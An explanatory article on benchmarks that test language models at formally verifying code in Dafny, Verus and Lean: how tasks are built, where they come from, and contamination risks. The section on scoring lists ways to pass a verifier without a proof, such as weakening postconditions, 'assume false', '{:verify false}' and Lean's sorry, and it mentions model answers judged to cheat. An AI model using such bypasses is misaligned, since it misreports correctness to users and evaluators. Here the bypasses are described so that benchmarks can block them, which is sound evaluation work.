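# Benchmarks for Formal Verification of Code by Language Models: How They Are Built, Where Their Problems Come From, and the Risk of Contamination

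## What a verification benchmark asks a model to do

Formal verification means proving that a program does what a precise written statement requires, with a machine checking the proof. A test checks the program's outputs on a few inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the statement allows. Proofs can take a lot of expert work. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel took eleven person-years, and that the extra code for verifying CompCert, a C compiler, is more than three times the size of the compiler.

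Large language models already write ordinary code fluently, and a machine can check any proof they produce, so researchers now ask them for verified code as well. Researchers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks that a model either solves or fails, and the result is a success rate. Much of the recent work uses one of three systems, Dafny, Verus or Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, as the established benchmark for Dafny, and reports that no benchmark for Verus or Lean is as well established. Benchmarks differ in what they give the model and what they require it to produce, so equal success rates can reflect quite different skills.

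### One program, from specification to proof

Misu and colleagues introduce Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, through a method that returns the smallest number in an array. Here it is with the variables renamed:

```dafny
method FindSmallest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m <= a[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
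{
  m := a[0];
  for i := 1 to a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m <= a[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
  {
    if a[i] < m { m := a[i]; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, meaning the caller must pass an array with at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the method must meet when it returns. The result `m` must be no larger than any element of the array and must itself be an element of the array. These lines and the method's header form the specification.

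The implementation is the executable part. It takes the first element as the candidate minimum, checks each remaining element, and replaces the candidate whenever it finds a smaller one.

The three `invariant` lines state loop invariants, which are conditions that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. Here they amount to "`m` is the smallest of the elements seen so far". Invariants compute nothing; they are a kind of proof annotation, text that a programmer adds so that the verifier can complete its proof. Misu and colleagues count six lines of formal annotation in this example, including the specification, and five lines of method body.

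Dafny's documentation lists what the verifier must prove and what it may assume. For FindSmallest, it must prove that `a[0]` exists, which follows from the precondition. When the loop starts, `i` is 1 and `m` equals `a[0]`, the only element seen so far, so the invariants hold. Dafny then assumes the invariants at the start of an arbitrary pass and must prove that they hold again at its end. If `a[i]` is smaller than `m`, then `m` takes that value, which is smaller than the old `m` and therefore smaller than every earlier element. Otherwise `m` stays the same and is no larger than `a[i]`. When the loop finishes, `i` equals `a.Length`, and substituting `a.Length` for `i` in the last two invariants gives the two postconditions.

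Without the invariants, the program would still run correctly, but Dafny would reject it because it could not connect the loop's iterations to the claim about the result. When Dafny checks code that calls a method, it uses only the method's specification, not its body. Misu and colleagues add a short `Main` method that calls `FindSmallest` on the array 1, 2, 3 and asserts that the answer is 1. Dafny proves this without running the program, because the specification guarantees that the result is in the array and is no larger than any element, so it must be 1.

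### Solvers and proof checkers

Dafny translates the code, the specification and the annotations into logical formulas called verification conditions. If these are all true, the program is correct. The course notes *Lecture 25* call the method weakest preconditions. For each statement, Dafny works out the least that must hold beforehand for the desired condition to hold afterwards. For example, `m <= a[k]` holds after `m := a[i]` only if `a[i] <= a[k]` holds before it. Dafny then passes the formulas to Z3, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which is an automatic logic engine with built-in support for arithmetic and similar subjects. Z3 looks for values that would make a formula false. If it can show that there are none, the formula is proved.

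Verus takes the same approach for programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Both tools are limited by the solver, which can fail to prove a true statement. *SMT solving and automation*, a chapter of the Verus guide, explains that no algorithm can settle all such formulas. It lists common difficulties, including statements with "for all" and "there exists", proofs that take Z3 too long, and loops, for which Z3 cannot in general find the invariant. Dafny's documentation adds that a proof that once succeeded may fail after a small edit or a change of Dafny version. An answer may therefore be rejected because the program is wrong, because the annotations are wrong or missing, or because the solver failed to prove something true.

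Lean requires more of the proof to be written out. It is a functional programming language and an interactive theorem prover, in which the program is a definition and the claim that it meets its specification is a separate theorem. The proof of that theorem is usually written as a script of tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". According to Lean's language reference, each tactic produces a term, and a small kernel does nothing but check these terms. A Lean version of FindSmallest might define the function by recursion on a list and prove the theorem by induction, with a case for each outcome of the comparison. Facts about order that Z3 would supply automatically need either an explicit step or a tactic that finds them. The difference is one of degree, because Lean also has automation. For example, its `mvcgen` tactic generates verification conditions from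 imperative code if the user supplies the loop invariants.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of verification system matters for a model. It covers 77 textbook algorithms and data-structure operations, with specifications that have the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini-3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, had fifteen rounds to repair its answers using the error messages. It solved 31 tasks in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean.

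In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic. In Verus, those errors persisted to the end, partly because of how Verus handles integers. A Verus version of FindSmallest would index the array with Rust's machine integers but use mathematical integers in its specification, so the model would have to write conversions between them. A method that summed the array would also need a proof that the total fits into a machine integer, which Dafny doesn't require because its `int` is unbounded. In Lean, the model cited nonexistent lemmas and misapplied some real ones.

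The gap between Dafny and the other two systems is large, but the order of Verus and Lean is less certain. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds, solved nine tasks in each. Those counts exclude answers that a second language model judged to cheat or to implement an easier algorithm than the one requested. With all answers accepted by the verifier included, the counts are 18 in Lean and 11 in Verus. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the specifications aligned can force the Lean versions into forms that a Lean user would not choose, so some of Lean's difficulty may come from the translation.

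Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, found the same order on a much larger collection. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one of nine models, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the mix of tasks differed by language. They explain the Lean result partly by training data, since models have trained mostly on Lean proofs in mathematics and much less on proofs about code. They add that Verus is newer than Dafny and that models have had less of it to learn from. Success in a given language thus depends on the logic of the task, how much of the proof the tool leaves to its user, and how much of the language was in the model's training data.

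### Five kinds of task

Any of the pieces of FindSmallest can be missing, and benchmarks differ in which ones they remove.

| Task | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in proof annotations | Specification, implementation, any existing lemmas | Invariants and assertions |
| Proving existing code | Specification, implementation | The whole proof, with whatever lemmas it needs |
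| Vericoding | Specification | Implementation and proof |
| Writing specifications | A description in ordinary language, sometimes code | Specification |
| From description to verified code | A description in ordinary language | Specification, implementation and proof |

**Filling in proof annotations** is the task in *DafnyBench*. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) took programs that Dafny already accepted, deleted every `assert` and `invariant` statement, which they call hints, and asked models to put back enough hints for the program to verify. From FindSmallest they would delete the three invariant lines without marking where they had been. The model has to work out why the loop is correct, but it doesn't have to design anything. The specification helps a good deal in this example, because two of the missing lines are the postconditions with `i` in place of `a.Length`. Misu and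 colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and PaLM-2, an earlier Google model, also wrote most of their invariants by closely following the postconditions.

**Proving existing code** is the wider task. Bursuc and colleagues call it verification and also list DafnyBench under it. In Lean, the model would receive the finished function and the theorem about it, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof belongs, and would have to replace `sorry` with a proof by induction. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) sets such tasks inside whole Lean repositories, where a function like FindSmallest would be one definition among many and its proof might depend on lemmas found only in that project.

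In **vericoding**, the model would see FindSmallest only down to the second `ensures` line. It can then choose its algorithm with the proof in mind. Sorting the array and returning the first element would be correct, but the model would also have to prove the sort correct, so a plain scan is the better choice. For this reason, Bursuc and colleagues let models revise the implementation between attempts, while two Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and Verina, require the implementation before the proof begins. Bursuc and colleagues report that models produce implementations easily but struggle with the proofs. Usage of the term still varies, and Zhao and colleagues at one point extend "vericoding" to include writing the specification, although their own tasks supply it.

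**Writing specifications** means turning a sentence such as "return the smallest number in the array" into a formal specification. The model has to account for the empty array, which has no smallest number, and state both postconditions, that the result is in the array and that no element is smaller. A verifier cannot grade the result because it takes the specification as given. The benchmark builder needs another way to judge it, such as a reference specification, test cases or a human reader.

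**Going from a description to verified code** combines the tasks above. Misu and colleagues gave GPT-4 one-sentence descriptions of 178 problems from MBPP, a collection of beginners' Python exercises, and asked for Dafny methods. Dafny accepted a method for 104 of the problems within five attempts each, but 48 of those methods had no postcondition. If FindSmallest lost its two `ensures` lines, Dafny would accept `m := 0` as its whole body, because there would be no postcondition to check.

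Stronger models do not remove the problem. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier research group's method, which uses Dafny as an intermediate step towards Python. On HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the outputs, but 94.7% of the accepted outputs had no `ensures` clause, and so no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues blame the measure rather than the method. The example in the original prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions, and the verifier's acceptance rate alone does not show whether programs have postconditions.

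### What counts as a success

When a benchmark supplies the specification, the basic scoring rule is that the verifier must accept the answer, and the answer must not change the specification or switch off any proof obligation. In the version Loughridge and colleagues state for Dafny, the completed program must verify, keep every `requires` and `ensures` statement, and contain neither `{:verify false}` nor `assume false`.

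Each part blocks a way to pass without proving that the code meets the given specification. If a model could edit the specification, it could replace both postconditions of FindSmallest with `ensures true`, which any result satisfies. The attribute `{:verify false}` tells Dafny to skip the method. The statement `assume false` makes the verifier accept a contradiction as fact, and since anything follows from a contradiction, every later proof obligation succeeds. Lean's counterpart is `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. A theorem that relies on an unproved lemma can look finished in the editor, but Lean's reference describes a command that prints the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any `sorry` in the lemmas it uses.

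Bursuc and colleagues enforce the rule through the way they assemble the file. The model returns only the blocks that fill marked gaps. A script checks these blocks for known bypasses and inserts the blocks into the original file, and the verifier runs on the result. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one block and close it in the next to comment out the specification between them, but they found no case of this.

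Annotation tasks also need a rule against changing the executable code, because a model that may rewrite a loop is no longer only filling in annotations. The three conditions in *DafnyBench* protect the specification but do not mention the executable code. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) pairs the model with a diff-checker that blocks changes to the program's logic. Benchmarks also differ in how many attempts they allow. Loughridge and colleagues gave each model up to ten and showed it the error message after each failure, while Bursuc and colleagues gave five on most tasks.

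### What the verifier leaves open

If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a program that violates its specification, then an accepted answer establishes that the implementation meets the specification. Soundness is a reasonable assumption, though a bigger one for Dafny and Verus than for Lean, because they rely on Z3, a large program with a history of bugs, while Lean's kernel is small. Lean's reference warns users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The same distinction applies to programs. If the specification of FindSmallest had only its first postcondition, the verifier would accept a method that returned one less than the minimum, and the benchmark would record a success.

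The quality of a specification depends largely on where it came from. A task's provenance is the set of sources it came from and the transformations applied to them. One task may have started as a Python exercise that a model translated into Dafny, another as a program that a student proved correct and posted on GitHub.

The source of a benchmark's tasks can also affect whether a model has already seen them. A benchmark is contaminated for a given model if its tasks or their solutions were in that model's training data. The overlap may be direct, as when the data includes the verified program itself, or indirect, as when it includes the Python exercise on which the program was based.

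A verifier cannot detect whether a model recalled a proof or worked it out. If a model was trained on FindSmallest with its invariants and reproduces them from memory, Dafny accepts the answer, because the proof is valid wherever it came from. That is fine for a programmer who needs the method. But people usually use a benchmark to judge how well a model will do on programs that nobody has verified yet, and a recalled proof is much weaker evidence of that than one the model had to work out.

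## How beginner Python problems became verification tasks

Writing a verified program by hand is slow, so benchmark builders reuse existing problems, and suites in Dafny, Verus and Lean often draw on the same few collections. The most reused is MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Programming), which researchers at Google published in 2021 to measure how well models write ordinary Python. It holds about 1,000 crowd-sourced exercises in arithmetic, sequences and string processing. Each has a short description, a function signature, a Python solution and three test cases. Exercise 764, for example, asks for a function that counts the digits in a string. None of the exercises has a formal specification, so anyone using them for verification has to write one.

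### From 1,000 exercises to 153 Dafny programs

Misu and colleagues wanted problems that paired a plain-language description with verified Dafny code. They found 188 GitHub repositories with Dafny code, but none had such descriptions, so they built their own set from MBPP.

| Step | Exercises left |
|---|---|
| MBPP as published | about 1,000 |
| Keep those whose solutions people had inspected by hand | 427 |
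| Drop those that need Python-specific types or libraries | 345 |
| Draw a random sample to limit costs | 228 |
| Set 50 aside as worked examples | 178 for testing models |
| Keep those with a satisfactory Dafny solution | 50 + 103 = 153 |

The 82 exercises dropped for depending on Python used features with no ready equivalent in Dafny, such as regular expressions. The sample of 228 and the 50 worked examples were both drawn at random, so the 50 should be about as hard as the 178.

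For each of the 50 exercises, two of the authors translated the Python solution into Dafny, wrote a specification and added annotations until the verifier accepted the program. This took about 220 hours, or more than four hours each, even though they began with a working solution. For the 178 test problems, they translated only the description, the signature and the test cases, and left the specification and the code to the model.

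The researchers tried three prompts, including the one-sentence prompt that produced 48 methods without postconditions. The programs in the final set came from a more elaborate one. GPT-4 first saw three similar exercises from the 50 and wrote a signature and postconditions. The researchers used this answer to find the five most similar worked examples, and GPT-4 saw those, with step-by-step explanations, before writing the whole method. With this prompt, Dafny accepted a method for 114 of the 178 problems within five attempts, and all 114 had postconditions.

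Two of the authors then compared each accepted method with its description. They judged the postconditions strong in 103 cases, meaning that the conditions precisely captured the possible outputs. In three cases the postconditions were too weak. For example, GPT-4's postcondition for interleaving three sequences specified only the length of the result. In the remaining eight cases, GPT-4 had misinterpreted the exercise. The 103 methods with strong postconditions joined the 50 hand-written ones to form MBPP-DFY-153.

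### What GPT-4's share of the work means

GPT-4 wrote two thirds of the programs in this set together with their specifications, so it was free to choose specifications that it could prove its programs met. Benchmark builders normally fix a specification before anyone tries to meet it.

Reviewers can throw out a weak specification, but two equally strong ones can differ a lot in how hard they are to verify. For the digit counter, a specification could define the right answer with a recursive function that goes through the string one character at a time, or as the size of the set of positions that hold a digit. Both definitions give the same number. The recursive one closely follows the program's loop, while a proof using the set needs extra facts about how a set's size changes when an element is added.

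Reviewers also make mistakes. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) ran an automatic consistency check on the 50 hand-written programs, 33 of which were within its scope. Six of the 33 were wrong. Five had a precondition that contradicted the description, and one had a postcondition that was too weak. The check did not cover GPT-4's 103 programs, whose specifications were checked only by the two authors reading them.

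The set leaves out the 75 of 178 test problems that GPT-4 failed to solve. Dafny rejected GPT-4's answers to 61 of them, the authors rejected 11 for weak or wrong postconditions, and for the other three GPT-4 apparently returned an explanation instead of code. In 31 of the 61 answers that Dafny rejected, the 2023 model had made syntax or type errors, so those problems were not necessarily hard to prove.

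Each of the 103 problems is therefore one that GPT-4 could already solve in 2023, given five attempts and some similar examples. A newer model should do well on them, and a high score is little evidence of how it would do on harder programs. Loughridge and colleagues also warn that the method may skew the set away from real-world Dafny problems that GPT-4 could not verify. This filter does not apply to the 50 hand-written programs, because their authors kept working on each one until it verified.

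### CloverBench's textbook programs

The other widely reused collection is CloverBench, which Sun and colleagues wrote from scratch. It began as 60 small Dafny programs like those in computer science textbooks. One of them returns the largest element of an array and is otherwise nearly the same as FindSmallest. Each program is a single method with no helper functions, and its description and specification must determine exactly one output for every input. Misu and colleagues were translating MBPP at about the same time, but Sun and colleagues note that those translations do not always meet these conditions.

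Every program comes in five versions, one correct and four deliberately wrong, because Sun and colleagues built the set to test whether their consistency check could tell them apart. Only the correct version matters for a benchmark of code generation. The programs were easy even at the time. GPT-4 wrote correct code for 53 of the 60 when given the specification, the description and three attempts with feedback from Dafny. Sun and colleagues also wrote Verus versions of 41 programs, which later researchers could build on.

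### Verus-Bench and what its builders left out

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVerus*, needed problems to test a tool that writes proof annotations for existing Rust code. No suite of such problems existed for Verus, so they assembled Verus-Bench, a set of 150 tasks, mostly by translating programs from other languages. The largest source was MBPP-DFY-153. They also used Verus's own tutorials and libraries, and Diffy, a suite of C programs that loop over arrays, taken from a 2021 software verification competition.

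| Source | Considered | Trivial | Left out for other reasons | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-DFY-153 | 153 | 67 | 8 too difficult to translate | 78 |
| CloverBench, Verus versions | 39 | 21 | 3 that the current Verus could not verify; 4 with weaker specifications than a variant already included | 11 |
| Diffy | 69 | 0 | 31 that need non-linear arithmetic | 38 |
| Verus tutorials and libraries | not given | not given | not given | 23 |

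A trivial task is one that the verifier accepts with no proof annotations. Here is an example from the Dafny translations of MBPP, with the names changed:

```dafny
method Hexagonal(n: int) returns (h: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures h == n * (2 * n - 1)
{
  h := n * (2 * n - 1);
}
```

One of the MBPP exercises is to compute the nth hexagonal number. The method's body repeats the formula in the postcondition, so a model has nothing to add. Many of the other exercises are this simple. In a slightly larger version of the Dafny set, Banerjee and colleagues found loops in only 79 of 164 programs, so the other 85 need no loop invariants.

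The eight MBPP programs that were too difficult to translate used features that Verus did not support well, such as floating-point numbers and strings. The 31 Diffy programs required facts such as the expansion of (i + 1)³, which Yang and colleagues considered irrelevant to a tool aimed at systems software.

Exercise 764 is an example of a non-trivial task after translation. In the Verus version, a recursive function defines the number of digits in a string, and the postcondition requires the Rust function, which counts with a loop, to return the same number. To prove that the two agree, Yang and colleagues use three loop invariants and two assertions. One invariant states that the count never exceeds the number of characters read so far, which lets Verus rule out an integer overflow. One assertion, inside the loop, relates the part of the string read so far to the part read one step earlier.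 The other, after the loop, states that the part read is now the whole string. The original exercise is for beginners, and most of the difficulty in the translated task comes from the verification language.

To avoid tailoring the benchmark to AutoVerus, Yang and colleagues had the MBPP and CloverBench tasks prepared by people who had not designed the tool. This could not undo the selection that had already taken place when GPT-4 failed on 75 problems.

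The mix of sources has a large effect on the total score. Yang and colleagues compared their tool with a baseline that repeatedly prompted GPT-4o for up to ten minutes per task. The baseline solved 67 of the 150 tasks (45%), including 43 of the 78 MBPP tasks (55%) but only 5 of the 38 Diffy tasks (13%). The same model would have scored considerably lower if the suite had contained twice as many Diffy tasks.

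### Other suites with the same ancestors

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, used a method called SAFE to train open models to write Verus proofs. They tested the models on VerusBench (no hyphen), a set of 139 hand-written tasks, with 78 from MBPP-DFY-153, 38 from the 2021 competition and 23 from Verus tutorials. Verus-Bench has the same number of tasks from each of these sources, plus 11 from CloverBench, and the two papers have several authors in common.

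Chen and colleagues also drew SAFE's training material from MBPP's training split and from CodeNet, a much larger collection of solutions to programming problems. They describe MBPP-DFY-153 as a Dafny version of MBPP's test set, which would keep the training and test exercises apart. Misu and colleagues, however, say they sampled at random from MBPP's hand-inspected exercises and do not mention a split. If their sample included exercises from the training split, the Python originals of some test tasks were in the pool that Chen and colleagues drew from.

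Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) used the same 78 MBPP tasks in *AlphaVerus*, but asked models to write the implementation as well as the proof. A model translates Dafny programs into Verus, and the successful translations become examples in its prompts. The Dafny programs came from DafnyBench, which includes the Dafny translations of MBPP problems. Unless Aggarwal and colleagues removed these first, the prompt for a test task could have contained a solved Verus version of the same exercise.

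Their other test set, 85 functions from a community translation of HumanEval into Verus, gives some idea of how much this could matter. Loughridge and colleagues do not list HumanEval among the sources for DafnyBench. With 256 samples per task, AlphaVerus raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, from 27% to 66% on the MBPP tasks and from 12% to 33% on the HumanEval functions. The HumanEval score rose at least as much proportionally, so overlap with MBPP cannot fully explain the gains.

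A separate group of verification tasks comes from HumanEval. For *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (2025), a team spent several weeks translating 132 of the problems into Dafny by hand, and contributed to a Verus collection that had reached 55 programs. The two groups differ in their exercises and in who wrote the specifications, but both start from public Python problems that could easily have appeared in models' training data.

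More than half of the tasks in *VERINA*, a Lean benchmark, come from the two older Dafny collections. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) translated 49 of Misu and colleagues' 50 hand-written programs themselves. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to translate 59 programs from CloverBench, then inspected and corrected the results. The remaining 81 tasks came from students on a theorem-proving course, who had often adapted problems from programming sites such as LeetCode.

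Ye and colleagues used only the hand-written part of the MBPP set, so Verina contains none of the specifications that GPT-4 wrote for that set. They also expanded the original descriptions, some of which were too short and ambiguous to base a formal specification on. The tasks from the Dafny collections are still the easier part of the benchmark. All the models that Ye and colleagues tested generally did better on them than on the students' problems.

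Newer suites include the same exercises indirectly, through DafnyBench. Bursuc and colleagues created vericoding tasks by removing the code and proofs from DafnyBench programs, and split longer files so that each task contained one method and its dependencies. The test suite in *SkillForge* (2026) includes 86 programs from DafnyBench. Neither paper reports how many of these tasks originally came from MBPP or CloverBench, so a reader who sees only "DafnyBench" among the sources could easily assume they were all collected from GitHub.

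### Why the counts disagree

Researchers give different sizes for both original collections. Misu and colleagues published 153 MBPP programs, and Yang and colleagues started from that number. Loughridge and colleagues give 153 when discussing earlier work but 164 when listing the contents of DafnyBench, and Banerjee and colleagues also use 164. For DafnyBench, 164 is correct, because its total of 782 is the sum of 164 MBPP programs, 62 CloverBench programs and 556 files from GitHub.

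Loughridge and colleagues do not explain the 11 extra programs, which may be GPT-4 methods that the original researchers did not approve. Dafny accepted 114 of GPT-4's methods, but the researchers approved only 103. Of the other 11, three had weak postconditions, and in eight GPT-4 had misunderstood the exercise. Adding all 114 to the 50 hand-written programs gives 164, the same number as in DafnyBench. The match could be a coincidence, and comparing the two lists of files would settle it.

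If the explanation is correct, it matters little for DafnyBench's own task, which supplies the code along with the specification. It matters more when someone reuses the specification for vericoding, because a model could then write code that satisfies the specification but doesn't solve the original exercise.

The original CloverBench paper describes 60 programs. Ye and colleagues count 62, as does DafnyBench, and Banerjee and colleagues count 63. These are probably counts of later versions, since Sun and colleagues said they expected to add programs. Loughridge and colleagues also give 66 in their survey of earlier benchmarks, without explanation. Counts of the Verus versions differ too, with Sun and colleagues reporting 41 and Yang and colleagues 39. The table below uses the number of programs that each suite actually took.

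| Suite | Language | Tasks | From MBPP | From CloverBench | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-DFY-153, Misu and colleagues | Dafny | 153 | 153 | 0 | 0 |
| CloverBench, Sun and colleagues | Dafny | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| DafnyBench, Loughridge and colleagues | Dafny | 782 | 164 | 62 | 556 from GitHub |
| Verus-Bench, Yang and colleagues | Verus | 150 | 78 | 11 | 38 from Diffy, 23 from Verus tutorials and libraries |
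| VerusBench, Chen and colleagues | Verus | 139 | 78 | 0 | 38 from the 2021 competition, 23 from Verus tutorials |
| AlphaVerus test sets, Aggarwal and colleagues | Verus | 163 | 78 | 0 | 85 functions from HumanEval |
| Verina, Ye and colleagues | Lean | 189 | 49 | 59 | 81 from students |
| Vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 12,504 | not stated | not stated | DafnyBench, HumanEval and others |
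| *SkillForge* test suite | Dafny | 178 | not stated | not stated | 86 from DafnyBench, 92 from Dafny's libraries and other repositories |

### Why related scores are not independent evidence

The more tasks two benchmarks share, the less a good result on one confirms a good result on the other. The best SAFE model, which wrote ten proofs for each task and made ten attempts to repair each one that failed, solved 98 of the 139 tasks in VerusBench, or 70.5%. If the same 139 tasks appear in Verus-Bench, which has 150, the model's score there must lie between 98 and 109, or 65% to 73%, because only 11 tasks would be new.

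The overlap is harder to see when a report lists the suites separately. Banerjee and colleagues list the Dafny versions of CloverBench, MBPP and HumanEval as separate benchmarks from DafnyBench, but 226 of DafnyBench's 782 programs (29%) come from CloverBench and MBPP. A method that gets better at those programs raises its scores on CloverBench, MBPP and DafnyBench.

Verina is written in Lean and Verus-Bench in Verus, so they share no formal text, and a model can fail on a Lean proof after succeeding on its Verus counterpart. Agreement between them is therefore better evidence than agreement between Verus-Bench and VerusBench. But Verina contains nearly all of the hand-written MBPP programs and nearly all of CloverBench, so many of the tasks Verus-Bench takes from those collections have a Lean counterpart. A model that knows the Python solution to an exercise has an advantage in both languages.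 A mistake in the Dafny specification can also pass into both suites unless the translators catch it.

Shared tasks are useful for comparing methods. Aggarwal and colleagues used the 78 MBPP tasks to compare three systems at filling in proof annotations. AlphaVerus solved 75.7%, AutoVerus with a 70-billion-parameter model 65.4%, and SAFE 59.0%. Easier exercises can't explain these differences because the tasks were the same, although the underlying models and the number of attempts differed. The ranking might not hold on other programs, and another suite derived from MBPP would be a poor test of whether it does.

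A model's results can differ sharply between tasks from different sources, so results from one source aren't a reliable guide to results from another. GPT-4o with repeated prompting did much better on the MBPP tasks than on those from Diffy, as described above. One of Chen and colleagues' trained models did better on the Diffy tasks, scoring 79% on them and 31% on those from MBPP with a single attempt per task.

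Chen and colleagues also built a test set outside this family, with 1,435 tasks from CodeNet. GPT-4o, given a long prompt of advice on writing Verus proofs, solved 25.9% of VerusBench at the first attempt but only 2.9% of the CodeNet tasks. The trained model scored about 43% on VerusBench and 44% on CodeNet. The comparison favours the trained model because it had learned from other CodeNet programs and because Chen and colleagues' specification generator wrote the test's specifications. But that advantage does not explain why GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored about nine times lower on the CodeNet tasks than on VerusBench.

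## Collecting verified programs from public repositories

A benchmark builder can collect programs that people have already verified and published instead of translating exercises. Each program comes with a specification, an implementation and a proof, so the builder only has to choose suitable programs and remove the part that the model should write. Large suites therefore take little work to build, but their content depends on what people have published.

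### From 15,000 files to 782 programs

Loughridge and colleagues built most of DafnyBench by searching GitHub for every public Dafny file from before the end of 2023 and then filtering the results.

| Step | Programs left |
|---|---|
| Download Dafny files from GitHub | about 15,000 |
| Remove near-duplicates | about 5,000 |
| Keep files that Dafny verifies, except CloverBench's own | 1,112 |
| Keep files with both postconditions and proof annotations | 556 |
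| Add CloverBench programs | 556 + 62 = 618 |
| Add MBPP programs | 618 + 164 = 782 |

Loughridge and colleagues ran Dafny 4.3.0 on each file to see which ones verified. A correct file could fail because it was written for an older version of Dafny or needed definitions from another file in the same project. The files that passed are therefore likely to be smaller and more self-contained than Dafny code in general. CloverBench's files were already on GitHub in benchmark form, so the researchers left them out of the scrape and added 62 of the programs separately.

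Of the 1,112 remaining files, 374 had no postcondition and 459 had no assertions or invariants. Removing both groups left 556 files, so 277 must have belonged to both. Dafny has little to check in a file without postconditions, and the model has nothing to restore if the file had no annotations to begin with. But the filter checked only whether a file had annotations, not whether Dafny needed them, and 113 of the 556 files left verify without any.

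### How minhash finds near-duplicates

GitHub holds many copies of the same file, partly because users copy whole repositories to work on them. Checking every pair of 15,000 files for duplicates would take over 112 million comparisons. Loughridge and colleagues used minhash, which estimates how similar two texts are from short numerical fingerprints.

The method breaks each file into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n adjacent symbols. It then measures the similarity of two files by their Jaccard index, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both files. If each file has 100 distinct n-grams and they share 90, the two files have 110 distinct n-grams in total and the index is 90/110, or about 0.82.

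A hash function then turns every n-gram into a random-looking number, and the method keeps only the smallest for each file. In the example, the smallest number overall is equally likely to come from any of the 110 n-grams. The two files have the same minimum only if that n-gram is one of the 90 they share, so the chance of a match is also 0.82. Repeating this with 250 different functions gives each file a fingerprint of 250 numbers, and these two fingerprints should agree in about 205 places.

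To avoid comparing every pair of fingerprints, the script divides each fingerprint into sections called bands. It treats two files as duplicates if their fingerprints match on every number in at least one band, then keeps one file from each group of duplicates.

Longer bands make the test stricter. Loughridge and colleagues do not give their similarity threshold, but a comment in their pseudocode suggests that one band is enough. With a single band, all 250 numbers would have to match, and two files with a Jaccard index of 0.99 would have about an 8% chance of that (0.99^250). If they used a single band, this step removed little except exact or almost exact copies.

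Even a looser setting would compare only the wording. Two students can solve the same exercise the same way with different variable names, and each new name changes every n-gram that contains it. Bursuc and colleagues later looked for duplicates by meaning, using a model that turns descriptions and specifications into vectors and places similar texts close together. They lowered a task's quality score if it had near-duplicates.

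Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models on part of DafnyBench and tested them on the rest. They kept near-duplicate programs on the same side of the split. This precaution suggests that DafnyBench still contains some near-duplicates, so a model that can solve a common exercise may get credit for it several times.

The order of the steps may also have excluded some finished programs. Loughridge and colleagues removed duplicates before they ran Dafny, so if a group contained both an unfinished program and its finished version, the script may have kept the unfinished one, which the next step would then have removed.

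### What is in DafnyBench

The average program has 1,916 characters, about 261 of which are in the deleted assertions and invariants that the model has to restore. Ma and colleagues made 750 harder tasks from the same files by also removing the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas, so that the model has to write both the code and the proof.

The programs average about two methods each, but one has 42. *SpecRL* (2026), which reused DafnyBench to test how well models write specifications, describes most of the programs as short, simple and limited to one method. It drew its test set only from the longest quarter of the usable programs so that easy cases would not inflate scores.

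The GitHub files came from more than 100 repositories, many with names that suggest coursework, such as `cs245-verification`, `CVS-handout1` and `assertive-programming-assignment-1`. A few, such as `ironsync-osdi2023`, appear to hold research systems. Loughridge and colleagues value these files because human programmers verified them, which balances the MBPP programs, included only if GPT-4 could verify them. This is an improvement, but much of the human-written code, like MBPP, consists of exercises.

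### Cutting tasks out of large systems

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean vericoding tasks and calls for harder benchmarks drawn from modern code. Two suites already take their tasks from large verified projects.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 tasks from eight systems verified with Verus. Its lead author also led the work on AutoVerus. The systems include an operating system, a memory allocator, a key-value store and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. The results split the tasks into nine groups because Anvil, the Kubernetes project, also contains a logic library that has little in common with its controller.

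Each task asks for the proof of one function or lemma, whose definitions may be spread over many files. Yang and colleagues cut it out of its project as follows:

1. They discard functions that need no proof annotations, and any code that the original developers advised them to skip.
2. They run Verus in a mode that logs every piece of code it uses to prove the chosen function, and assemble those pieces into a single file.
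3. They remove all the proofs from that file, including those of other functions, which the model could otherwise imitate.
4. They tell Verus to assume that everything except the chosen function meets its specification.

The model then has every definition it needs, so any failure is in writing the proof rather than in finding the code.

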